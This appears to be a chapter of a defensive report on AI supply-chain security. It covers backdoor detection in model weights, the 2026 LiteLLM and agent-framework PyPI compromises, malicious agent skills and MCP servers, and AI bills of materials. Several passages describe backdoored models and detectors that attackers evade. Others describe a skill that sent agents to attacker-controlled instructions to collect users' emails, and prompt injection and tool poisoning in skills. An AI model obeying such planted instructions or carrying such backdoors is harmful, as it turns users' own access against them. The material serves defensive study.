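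### Can a test show that a model has no backdoor?

No test of a model's behaviour can rule out a backdoor, because nobody can try every input. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, and a trigger may be longer, or a style instead of a phrase. Trying phrases that only resemble the trigger doesn't help much either. In the fine-tuning experiment, the models usually responded normally to such phrases.

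Examining the weights directly avoids this search. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, devised a statistic that, without running the model, ranks every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to belong to a trigger. Khilar fixed the ranking rule before creating the test cases, and the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoors. However, both models tested, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are tiny by current standards. The rule also failed against an attacker who trained the model to evade it, although traces of the trigger remained in the weights. Khilar explains this failure but doesn't claim to have fixed it. If the trigger is a writing style, there might be no single token to find.

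Other methods look for unusual behaviour while a model runs or trains. One checks whether the model is suspiciously confident in its output, and another tracks how its weights shift during extra training on clean data. *BackFlush* (2026), which proposes a rival method, argues that these detectors assume narrow, explicit triggers and fail on subtler attacks such as misinformation. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), a study of the Gaperon models, raises the possibility that a backdoor from pretraining works through the parts of the model that handle ordinary language, in which case there may be nothing unusual to detect.

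When a detector finds a likely trigger phrase, the company can test it by putting the phrase into a document, but a clean result rules out only the kinds of backdoor the detector can recognise. Signatures and documentation can help establish who supplied the model, but not how it will respond to an unknown trigger.

The company therefore has to limit what a backdoor could achieve. Ordinary code can restrict the classifier's output to three labels, so a backdoor could at most misfile a document. A backdoor in a model that chooses tool calls could do as much damage as a successful prompt injection, and the bank server's check on account numbers limits both. The company could also run a second classifier from an unrelated developer on its live documents, because a test set almost never contains the trigger. If the classifiers disagreed, an employee could check whether the document might contain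 the trigger, though a disagreement wouldn't prove that either model had a backdoor.

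## How do packages, tool servers and skills bring in an attack?

The invoice company can keep its document classifier in a container with no credentials and no network connection. It can't do that with the Python framework that runs its agents, because the framework has to reach the hosted model, the knowledge base and the MCP servers. The framework also relies on packages of code that other people publish, and each package runs with the framework's permissions. In 2026, attackers added credential-stealing code to genuine packages that developers use to build agents.

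MCP servers and skills can also bring in hostile code, but an attack may need only a few sentences of plain English in one of them.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that lets a program use models from over a hundred providers through one interface. It often has access to the keys for all of them, which makes it a valuable target. On 24 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. The group had gained publishing access by attacking Trivy, a program that LiteLLM's developers used to look for security flaws.

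Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, had disclosed an earlier break-in on 1 March. It then replaced its credentials over a few days, without cancelling all the old ones at once. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), Aqua said the attacker could have used a token (a digital key) that still worked to copy the new credentials.

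On 19 March, TeamPCP used Aqua's credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. Many projects run Trivy in a build pipeline, a series of automated steps that tests and publishes their software, and request it by a tag such as a version number. Whoever controls the repository can move a tag to different code. According to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), the attackers also moved 76 of the 77 tags in one Trivy repository. Projects that used those tags ran the attackers' code the next time their pipelines started.

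LiteLLM's pipeline ran the Trivy scanner without specifying an exact version, according to a responder's account in HackerNoon, *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. The infected scanner read the memory of the machine running the pipeline and found the token LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, as Techzine's *TeamPCP vergiftigt Python-libraries via supply chain-aanval* explains. The attackers used the token to upload their own versions, without needing to change LiteLLM's source code on GitHub. Researchers at Endor Labs, cited in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, found the malicious code only in the PyPI versions, so a developer who checked the source code on GitHub would not have seen it.

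The LiteLLM malware copied cloud credentials, login keys for other machines, database passwords and environment variables (settings that often hold secrets). It encrypted these and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. It also installed a program that regularly fetched new commands, and tried to spread to other machines in the same cluster.

TeamPCP used credentials from one project to attack the next. Between the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks, it released a worm on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The worm stole publishing tokens and used them to infect the packages they gave access to. On 27 March, the group published two malicious versions of Telnyx, a Python package for telephone services.

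### What made the code run

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the LiteLLM malware as running on installation. Datadog's analysis of the files shows that this isn't quite right.

In LiteLLM version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the proxy server module and ran when a program loaded that module. In version 1.82.8, the attackers added a .pth file. Python executes any commands in the .pth files in its package folder every time it starts, so the malware ran whenever any Python program started in that environment, even one that never used LiteLLM. Endor Labs found the infected proxy module in 1.82.8 as well. The Telnyx malware ran when a program imported the package.

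A machine that installed 1.82.7 but never loaded the proxy module probably didn't run the malware. A machine that installed 1.82.8 avoided running it only if someone deleted the file before Python started again, which is unlikely on a build machine. Even uninstalling the package with pip, Python's standard installer, starts Python.

### Downloads and victims

PyPI received the first report of the malicious LiteLLM releases 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. It quarantined them 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload, which blocked further downloads. By then, people and automated systems had downloaded them more than 119,000 times.

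Other accounts give a much shorter exposure, about 45 minutes in HackerNoon and 40 minutes in SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI carried out the quarantine. The shorter times also don't fit the download count. LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, so 45 minutes would account for only about 77,000 downloads even if every installation had fetched a malicious version.

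PyPI used the same rate to estimate the share of installations that were unpinned, meaning they accepted the newest version. At 1,700 a minute, there would have been about 258,000 installations during the attack. The 119,000 malicious downloads are 46% of that, and PyPI gives a range of 40% to 50%. This assumes that installations ran at their weekly average, but the attack took place on a Tuesday, when pipelines are probably busier than at the weekend, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

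The number of victims is harder to establish, since one pipeline may download the same package many times a day. In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). CloudSEK, another security company, estimated that the attack had affected 2,500 organisations and over 430,000 pipelines, but cautioned that these figures were a reconstruction and needed independent verification. A company's domain could appear in the archive because the attackers took a working key to its systems, or only because a file on somebody else's infected machine mentioned it.

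Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, has confirmed that it was a victim. The extortion group Lapsus$ claims to have taken up to four terabytes of data from the company, according to Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*. Mercor has not confirmed the amount or whether the published samples are genuine.

### LiteLLM's second compromise

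After March, LiteLLM's developers switched to trusted publishing, which removes the need to store a publishing token. The registry records which repository and workflow (the file that defines the pipeline's steps) may publish a package. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed proof of identity, which the registry exchanges for a credential that expires within minutes. LiteLLM's developers also began signing their container images and allowed releases only from an account tied to one office laptop, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*.

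On 21 October 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0. The LiteLLM team first suspected a recently patched vulnerability, but later traced the attack to a key that somebody had put in a public repository in May, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*. The team had noticed the mistake but never revoked the key. On 10 October, the attacker used it to enter an experimental agent platform and take a GitHub token that belonged to the organisation's owner, then used the owner's access to steal two engineers' tokens.

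Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. The attacker triggered the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The altered workflow took its code from a look-alike repository, "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm", and LiteLLM's release system signed the result. The cloud security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000. According to The Vanguard USA, the attacker started trying stolen AWS keys on AI models after about four and a half hours.

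### Microsoft's agent-framework

On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's open-source Python toolkit for building agents. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework*, both used a .pth file, as LiteLLM 1.82.8 had, so the malware ran the next time Python started, even if no program imported the framework. The malicious versions still loaded Microsoft's genuine core package, and the user's agents kept working normally.

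The malware searched configuration files and the environment variables of up to 300 other running processes. It also requested new access tokens from cloud services, but StepSecurity, one of the companies that analysed it, found no confirmation that any service had issued one.

PyPI quarantined the first version, 1.26.1, after 31 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. Two minutes later, the attacker uploaded 1.26.2, which PyPI removed after about eight minutes. The attacker had renamed the start-up file and added a request for GitHub Actions tokens, which give access to build pipelines.

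The second upload showed that the attacker could still publish, because PyPI accepts a new release only from someone who has permission to publish at the time. Quarantine stops people from downloading a release but doesn't cancel the uploader's credentials. The attacker may have had a stolen token, a hijacked account or control of the release workflow, but none of the security companies has explained which.

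A user who heard that 1.26.1 was malicious and upgraded immediately could therefore have installed more malware. StepSecurity advised users to rebuild affected machines and pin the package to 1.26.0, the last clean release. At the end of November, Microsoft was still keeping the source repository closed and could not say when it would reopen, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*.

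| Malicious release | What triggered the code | Time before removal | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 | Loading the proxy module | 2 h 32 min | Over 119,000 with 1.82.8 |
| LiteLLM 1.82.8 | Any start of Python, or loading the proxy module | 2 h 32 min | Included above |
| Telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 | Importing the package | 3 h 42 min | Unknown |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | Any start of Python | 1 h 44 min | About 49,000 |
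| agent-framework 1.26.1 | Any start of Python | 31 min | Unknown |
| agent-framework 1.26.2 | Any start of Python | About 8 min | Unknown |

TechRadar's estimate of about 150 downloads for the agent-framework releases is only the package's average rate multiplied by the time they were available.

Malware of this kind could get around the invoice company's check on account numbers. If the bank server ran on the same machine as the agents, the malware could steal the bank key, and an attacker could then send payment orders directly to the bank. The company should run the bank server on a separate machine and ask the bank to keep its own list of approved accounts.

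### When the hostile part is an instruction

A malicious package has to run code on the victim's machine, but a malicious skill can instead instruct the agent to use the access it already has to files, commands and accounts. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, points out that this requires no conventional exploit. According to The Hacker News (2026), an agent gives a skill roughly the same authority as the user's own prompt.

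In June 2026, the security company AIR demonstrated how such a skill could pass inspection. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examines the file, which was still on GitHub in September. The skill's stated purpose was to build a web page with Google Stitch, a real design tool. Before starting, the agent had to read Stitch's documentation, treat it as the most reliable source, install anything missing and avoid bothering the user with technical details.

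These are reasonable instructions for a new tool, but the documentation link led to a site that AIR controlled. After the skill passed review, AIR changed the linked page, and agents that used the skill received the new instructions. In the demonstration, the agents only collected the user's email address.

*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill as safe. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, but nobody else has confirmed this figure. The scanners' failure is more believable, because the file contained no malicious code and the harmful instructions were on another website. Recording the file's hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, would not have revealed the change on that website either, because the file stayed the same.

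An MCP server hosted by its developer poses a similar problem, because the developer can change the server's code at any time without the user downloading anything new.

### TrojanPony

Skills can carry ordinary malware too. In a campaign that AIR named TrojanPony, attackers copied popular skills for coding agents and added malicious Windows programs. The copies mostly worked as users expected. According to Tamindir's *Sahte Claude Code Projeleri, Bilgisayarınıza Trojan Bulaştırabilir*, one copy ran its malware during installation, and another could run it each time the agent used the skill.

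The malware started with a genuine, digitally signed updater for Notepad++, a text editor. The updater loaded a malicious library that the attackers had put in its folder. That library set Microsoft Defender to ignore certain folders and installed a program called MopsStealer, which could download further components to steal passwords.

On 26 November, AIR counted 487 public repositories that contained the malware. Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026) stresses that this is not a count of infected computers. Of the repositories, 413 were copies of the fake skills, and 20 were genuine projects of a developer whose GitHub token the attackers had stolen. Most of the others were bot-made copies of a fake video game.

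Three days later, one of the malicious skills was still in a public directory, skills.sh, and three automated scanners had passed it. This failure is more troubling than the one in AIR's demonstration because the malicious files were in the skill itself, where the scanners could have found them.

### What OX Security found

OX Security, which sells software security tools, analysed 542,207 components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and skills between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of the MCP servers OX flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (hostile instructions in a tool's description), and 16% contained code that ran on installation or import. Among flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 0% contained code that ran on installation or import, and 44% contained instructions to send data out.

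These percentages cover only components that OX had flagged, so they don't show how common malicious servers or skills are. They also depend on how OX searched, because a scanner that looks for suspicious wording will find many cases of it. Skills can run code on installation despite the 0% figure, as one of the TrojanPony skills did.

OX also reported that 67% of the flagged MCP servers ran on machines the publisher controlled, so outsiders could not check the code. OX could identify a source owner for only 70%, compared with 93% of npm packages.

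OX also found that 82% of the flagged servers were malicious in the first version that it saw, which limits how much weight to put on AIR's demonstration. For most of them, a careful review before installation would have been more useful than an alarm for later changes. However, servers that become malicious later are harder to catch, especially when their code runs elsewhere, so OX's sample may under-represent them.

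### Pinning, waiting and mirroring

PyPI advises developers to use a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package a program needs. The installer then rejects any package file that doesn't match. A company with a lock file would have avoided all seven malicious releases in the table unless it updated the lock file in the few hours when they were available. A lock file would have failed to protect agent-framework users only if they updated it during the 40 minutes or so when the malicious release was available, although IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* claims that lock files would not have protected these users.

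Build tools need the same care. LiteLLM could have pinned Trivy to a Git commit hash, which the attackers couldn't have pointed at different code as they did with the tags.

Companies still have to upgrade eventually, and PyPI suggests setting the installer to ignore releases less than, for example, three days old. The malicious versions in all the attacks in the table were gone within four hours, so this delay would have kept them all out.

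Malware might survive longer if everybody waited, because users sometimes discover it. Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, raised the first alarm about LiteLLM after the malware caused havoc on his own computer. But security companies also scan new releases without using them in real systems, and three of them caught the agent-framework malware that way. A bigger drawback is that urgent security fixes would arrive late. PyPI recommends combining the delay with a tool that finds known flaws and lets those fixes through.

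The delay should apply to the whole machine, because coding agents install packages too. Bloom Security estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and up to about 350 on a developer's (reported in Adebayo, 2026, *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*).

An agent could override the delay with a single option. An internal mirror is the company's own copy of the registry, containing only versions the company has approved. It is harder to get around than the delay if the network also blocks the public registry. If the mirror automatically copied every new release, it would pass on malware just as the public registry does.

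### Limiting what the malware can send

Malware is much less useful to an attacker if it can't contact them. The malware in LiteLLM and agent-framework sent stolen data to addresses that a build machine has no reason to contact, so a list of permitted addresses would probably have blocked those transfers. The same list would have kept an agent from reading AIR's fake documentation.

The Trivy attackers had prepared for this defence. If their malware couldn't reach its own server, it used the victim's GitHub token to create a public repository and uploaded the stolen data there. Most build pipelines need GitHub, so defenders can't simply block it.

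The company should therefore also keep valuable credentials away from build machines. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder, quoted by Help Net Security, recommends deleting each build environment when its job finishes and using credentials that expire within an hour. A thief who acts quickly could still use them, but they would have expired by the time somebody searched an archive of stolen data. Anyone who has installed a malicious release still needs to revoke the credentials it could reach.

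### Reviewing instructions

Reviewing a skill means reading all of its text and following every link. The reviewer should check that each address belongs to the product it names, then copy any documentation the agent needs into the skill so that outsiders can't change it. Hoppe prefers to write skills in-house, which is practical because most are short text files. Skills that include programs also need a code review, as TrojanPony shows.

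A reviewer can read a remote MCP server's tool descriptions but can't verify the code behind them. Where possible, the invoice company should run the supplier-records server on its own machine at a fixed version, so that the code and descriptions don't change. The company also has to know which servers its agents use, and inventories can miss servers whose developers have abandoned them. If a server has to stay on someone else's machines, the company can limit the records it sends there and treat every reply as untrusted text.

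### The case for trusted publishing

PyPI recommends trusted publishing to package maintainers because its credentials expire within minutes, whereas a stolen long-lived token can be useful for months. Both LiteLLM and Telnyx adopted trusted publishing after March.

In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed that npm's version of the system identified an approved repository by its name and ignored its permanent ID number. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, an attacker could often register the old name, add a workflow file with the right filename and publish a new version of the package. As with the abandoned model names on Hugging Face, whoever took over the name inherited the trust placed in its previous owner.

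Bloom tested the attack on its own package and counted more than 1,500 others exposed, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026). GitHub, which owns npm, said it had validated the report and released fixes. Smith's *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations* (2026) explains that an approval now expires unless the maintainer successfully publishes with it within 48 hours, and that the first successful release ties the approval to the repository's permanent identity.

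GitHub has not said whether it did the same for approvals that maintainers had used before the change. Golan Myers, a researcher at Bloom, said it was unknown whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

GitHub could fix that flaw, but trusted publishing will always depend on trusting the people who can change the approved repository. On 9 September, an attacker with access to a maintainer's account rewrote the release workflow for an npm package containing an MCP server. The malicious version was the latest release for almost 36 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*. Its malware ran when a user started the server. The release had valid provenance, a signed record of where and how the package was built. A commentary in SC Media, *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, describes the same problem in August, when somebody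 took over the account behind keyv, a widely used JavaScript package.

A provenance record is still useful if someone checks its contents. The build records for LiteLLM's malicious October container image named the look-alike repository, so automatically comparing that name with the correct one would have revealed the extra hyphen. This check would not have helped in the August and September attacks, because the attackers used the genuine repositories.

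On balance, maintainers should use trusted publishing. In March, the attackers needed only one token from LiteLLM's pipeline to publish. In October, the attacker had to obtain the tokens of the owner and two engineers, and was helped by LiteLLM's recent decision to relax a safety rule. However, users should not treat valid provenance as proof that a package is safe.

Maintainers can add a human check before release. Since May 2026, npm has offered staged publishing, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication, as @IT's *「悪意あるnpmパッケージをインストールさせない」 GitHubが発表した2つの防止策* (2026) explains. This could stop an attacker who controls the repository but not the maintainer's second factor. LiteLLM's approval step failed because an attacker could pass it with only stolen GitHub tokens. Approval should require something not stored on the computers or accounts that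 run the release, such as a physical security key.

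## What does an AI bill of materials record, and what does it miss?

When PyPI quarantined two malicious LiteLLM releases in March 2026, companies that built agents in Python had to find out whether they had installed either one. That can be hard because installers often fetch a package automatically as a dependency (a package that another package needs), so the developer may never have heard of it.

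A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory that makes such a search quick. It gives each component's name, version and supplier, and shows which components include which others. In 2021, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a list of the minimum details an SBOM should contain. In *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) say the list became influential because software companies, security researchers and open-source developers had agreed on it together.

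An SBOM of the invoice system would list the Python framework and the packages it depends on. It could easily omit the document classifier, the data used to train it and the hosted model, because none of these is a software package. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) includes them, along with each model's lineage, meaning the datasets and any earlier model its developer built it from. Lineage has to be recorded because engineers can't tell from a model's weights where they came from, whereas they can read a package's source code to see what it does.

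### The G7's minimum elements

In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries agreed on a list of minimum elements for these inventories, which they call SBOMs for AI. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency, ANSSI, presents the list as guidance on what people can reasonably expect from such a record, and expects it to change as AI does. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group sorts 50 elements into seven clusters.

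| Cluster | Examples of elements | What the invoice company might enter |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Author, timestamp and signature of the inventory itself | The security team's name and signature |
| System level properties | Components, data flow, intended application area | The path of a letter from the inbox to the planner agent |
| Models | Identifier, producer, hash, lineage, training, licence | The classifier's exact version and the model it came from |
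| Datasets properties | Provenance, sensitivity, hash, licence | The letters used to train the classifier |
| Infrastructure | Libraries, frameworks, tools, link to a hardware inventory | The Python framework and its packages |
| Security properties | Controls, certifications, link to known vulnerabilities | The bank server's check on account numbers |
| Key performance indicators | Robustness tests, uptime, time taken to resolve incidents | The share of doctored invoices that led to a payment in the last test |

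The generation context is a metadata element that records the stage at which the author made the inventory, such as before or after the build. This matters because an inventory made from source code may show only that the program needs some version of LiteLLM, while one made after the build can show which version was installed.

The elements are voluntary and supplement the general SBOM elements. If a value isn't available, such as the hash of a model the author can't download, the author should mark it as unknown.

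The Working Group considered an element for a system's level of autonomy but left it out, partly because countries may handle the subject differently. It acknowledged that the information could help people judge how much harm a compromise might do. The omission is serious for agents because two invoice systems could have the same models and packages even if one needs an employee's approval for every payment and the other pays on its own.

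Friedman and Leiserson object that a list whose elements are "not mandatory" can't serve as a baseline. This argument is weak, because a voluntary list can still define what a complete record contains. Their criticism of the list's vagueness is more persuasive, since two companies could fill in "security controls" so differently that no program could compare the results. Their own starting list has 21 fields, all about datasets and models, because they expect a full SBOM to cover the software. Some of these fields, such as a dataset's country of origin, are still hard to fill in consistently.

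### File formats and legal duties

The two main formats for exchanging these inventories are CycloneDX, maintained by OWASP and the standards body Ecma, and SPDX, maintained by the Linux Foundation. A CycloneDX file begins with the format's name and version and a serial number for the inventory. It then lists components, each with a type, name, version and usually a package URL, a standard identifier such as "pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.8". Vulnerability databases can use the same identifiers, so a program can check an inventory for known flaws without relying on inexact name matches.

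CycloneDX and SPDX can both describe models and datasets. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues) says that CycloneDX lists a dataset as a component of type "data", whereas SPDX treats it as a generic file or package. That paper promotes an alternative, and its account of SPDX may be too harsh, since *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) notes that SPDX 3.0 added fields specifically for AI. The bigger obstacle is that nobody has settled which fields a supplier must fill in, so a valid file can be nearly empty.

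An AIBOM can help a company meet some legal duties, although few laws explicitly require one. Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires technical documentation that covers a system's architecture, software components, training methods, data provenance and testing. The law firm Morgan Lewis finds in its briefing *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that the G7 elements overlap with this annex and with articles 11 and 13, which apply to providers of high-risk systems. A company could reuse its AIBOM records in the Act's documentation, but would still have to add any required information they lack.

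US rules on software bills of materials (SBOMs) vary by sector. Makers of medical devices that count as "cyber devices" must give the Food and Drug Administration an SBOM, and the agency may refuse an application without an adequate one. The Commerce Department proposed requiring a similar filing for connected vehicles but dropped the requirement after companies objected that the information was sensitive. Companies must instead keep evidence, which can include an SBOM, that they have checked their supply chains, and provide it on request. In January 2026, the government stopped requiring statements from software suppliers for all federal purchases and let each agency decide what to require based on risk.

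The invoice company probably falls outside most of these rules. Morgan Lewis expects voluntary guidance of this kind to reach companies anyway, through contracts, insurance questionnaires and customers' security reviews.

### An inventory for the invoice system

Suppose that the invoice system's Python framework uses LiteLLM to reach the hosted model, and that the company rebuilt the system on 24 March 2026, while the malicious releases were available. Its AIBOM is version 41, which the security team generated after the build and signed. A shortened, readable version might look like this, with invented details except for LiteLLM:

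| Component | Version and fingerprint | Source | Use and access | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Provider's release name | AI company | Chooses tool calls for all three agents | Hash, training data |
| Document classifier | Git commit, hash of weights | Public model hub | Sorts incoming files; no credentials or network | Details of training |
| Classifier's training letters | Name only | Classifier's developer | Training of the classifier | Hash, origin of the letters |
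| Agent framework | 3.4.0, hash | PyPI | Runs all three agents | None |
| LiteLLM | 1.82.8, hash | PyPI, through the framework | Holds the key to the hosted model | None |
| Supplier-records server | 1.9.2, hashes of code and tool descriptions | Outside developer | Searches supplier records | How the developer built it |
| Bank server | 2.1.0, hash | The company | Submits payments; separate machine with the bank key | None |
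| Knowledge base | Nightly snapshot | Suppliers and the company | Reader writes, planner reads | Origin of older documents |
| Agents' memory | Nightly snapshot | The agents | All three agents read and write | Origin of older entries |
| Agents' instructions | Hash of each prompt | The company | Guide each agent | None |

A real file would have many more rows, because a framework can depend on dozens of packages. This version goes beyond the G7 list, which has no separate element for an agent's instructions or a tool's description. It also adds an access column, which a responder will need first.

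### The day a component turns out to be bad

On the day of the LiteLLM attack, a responder at the invoice company would search the inventory for LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. The package URL allows an exact match, and the search would find LiteLLM in version 41 of the inventory. The responder could then follow the dependency links from LiteLLM to the framework, and from the framework to the three agents.

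Next, the responder must work out what the malware could have stolen. The inventory shows that LiteLLM holds the key to the hosted model and that the bank key is on another machine. The company should revoke the model key and every other credential on the agents' machine, then rebuild that machine. It should also check whether the malware spread to the bank server, since the LiteLLM malware tried to reach other machines in the same cluster.

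The responder should search old inventories too. If the company rebuilt the system that evening and got a clean version of LiteLLM, version 42 would show no match, even though the malware had run for hours and stolen the keys. The malicious releases were available for about two and a half hours, so a weekly inventory would probably never have listed them. The company needs an AIBOM for every build and should keep all the old ones.

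Build tools are easy to forget because they aren't part of the finished program. Attackers got into LiteLLM through Trivy, a scanner in its build pipeline, and an inventory of LiteLLM's own components might not have listed Trivy. The G7's infrastructure cluster includes software needed to deliver an AI system, so a company can list its build tools there.

A responder looking for a bad model can search for its hash, which finds exact copies even if they have been renamed. But fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash. If somebody discovered a backdoor in the model that the classifier was fine-tuned from, the responder would find the connection only through the lineage field. If a dataset were poisoned, the responder would look for models trained on it. This inventory lists the training letters by name but gives no hash, so the responder couldn't tell whether the developer had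 used the poisoned version. The company would have to ask the developer and treat the classifier as suspect in the meantime.

The search would find nothing useful about the €48,000 payment. The AIBOM lists the knowledge base as one component, without listing its thousands of letters individually, and every model, package and server in the system could match its entry. An AIBOM helps with attacks on components, but the evidence of an attack through a supplier's letter is in the documents and logs.

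### What 97,940 generated inventories contain

Erfan and colleagues tested how much of an AIBOM a program can fill in from public information. They ran OWASP's AIBOM generator on the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads, about 3% of the hub's models. The generator, not the model's publisher, produced each CycloneDX inventory, using the model's public page and files.

The generator also scores each inventory out of 100. In each of five categories, it multiplies the share of fields present by the points available. It then reduces the total by up to 25% if important fields are missing.

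| Category | Points available | Average share of fields present | Often present | Often missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | Format, serial number | None |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | Supplier, main purpose | Autonomy, standards followed |
| Basic component information | 20 | 82% | Name, version, package URL | Licence, in 27% of cases |
| Model card | 30 | 20% | Type of tokenizer | Limitations, safety risks, intended use |
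| External references | 10 | 68% | Download location | Research paper |

The inventories scored 54.3 on average, and none scored above 68.7. These scores overstate how much the models' publishers disclosed, because the generator filled in the required fields for every model and the same two metadata fields for nearly every one. Those fields account for 28 of the roughly 57 points that an average inventory earned before deductions, so about half the score hardly depends on the model.

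The fields specific to AI were much less complete. Only 39% of the inventories named a dataset, 17% gave technical limitations and 10% assessed safety risks. Almost all had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 had one that Erfan and colleagues considered meaningful. The other descriptions contained placeholder text.

Some of these gaps probably come from the generator rather than the publishers. No inventory stated the model's intended use, although this is a standard part of a model card, the page on which a publisher describes a model. It is more likely that the generator can't extract this field than that all 97,940 publishers left it out, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction rules may have affected their results. The same caution applies to the zeros for ethical considerations and training information.

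How much publishers document also affects what the inventories contain. Inventories included technical limitations for 49% of models with both a research paper and a named dataset, compared with 7% of models with neither. Most of the sampled models (84%) generate text, and the results might differ for private models or other hubs.

The score measures whether a field has content, not whether the content is true. A publisher could name a harmless dataset, train on a poisoned one and get full marks for the field. The fields in the study also don't include a hash of the weights, which a responder would need to identify a bad model. Many of the 269 inventories with the top score described compressed or redistributed copies of well-known models such as Llama and Gemma, so a high score doesn't show that a model came from its original developer.

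### What a signature adds

A hash shows whether a file has changed since somebody computed the hash, but anyone who replaces the file can also replace the hash beside it. A digital signature makes such a replacement detectable. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether it has changed since. An attestation is a signed statement about a process, for example that a certain training run used these datasets and produced those weights.

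Vandendriessche and colleagues built AIBoMGen to produce such statements during training, so that nobody has to trust the model's developer to report honestly. The developer submits a model, a dataset and settings such as the number of passes through the data. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs an attestation that links them. It then generates and signs a CycloneDX inventory. A customer who receives the model can compare its hash with the signed one.

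Vandendriessche and colleagues report that, in their own tests, AIBoMGen reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files and added almost nothing to the training time. Its guarantee depends on preventing developers from running their own code on the platform, because they might use that code to falsify the record. As a result, AIBoMGen supports only a few kinds of task in one framework, TensorFlow. It also covers only training, not what happens to the model afterwards. Its designers call it a proof of concept.

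The customer also has to trust the platform. AIBoMGen checks its own containers for flaws with Trivy, the scanner involved in the LiteLLM attack. There is no sign that the attack affected AIBoMGen, but an attacker who took over such a platform could sign false records that would pass every check.

Safronov and colleagues designed TAIBOM to cover more of a model's lifecycle. It signs separate records for training data, code, weights and the deployed system, and links each record to those before it. If somebody swaps the weights after testing, the new weights' hash won't match the signed record. If a library in the training code turns out to have a flaw, the links show which models depended on it.

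TAIBOM, which its paper also presents as a way to detect poisoned data, can reveal only that a dataset changed after someone signed it. If an attacker planted the poisoned documents before the signing, the hash covers them too, and the signature is valid. AIBoMGen has the same limit. If a developer trained a model on a poisoned dataset, it would accurately record that the dataset was used, but not that it was poisoned.

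Safronov and colleagues warn that "trusted" in TAIBOM's name doesn't mean secure. They haven't yet worked out how to withdraw trust from everything built on a component that later proves malicious, so a responder may find that old signatures still pass verification after the component is known to be malicious.

Hashing petabytes of data takes a long time, so Safronov and colleagues suggest hashing only a sample of the blocks. This would catch widespread damage, but an attacker who needs only 250 documents could put them all in one block. A check of 1% of the blocks would then miss them 99% of the time.

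### Tools that arrive after the inventory

An AIBOM describes a system when it is generated, but an agent can add tools afterwards. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) explains why even the planned tools are hard to list. Python and JavaScript projects usually name their packages in a standard file that a scanner can find, but MCP servers have no such convention. The most common filename, "mcp.json", appeared in only 30.7% of the repositories that used a configuration file for their servers. The study also found no vulnerability database for MCP servers, and 62.8% of the applications had no approval step before the model called a tool.

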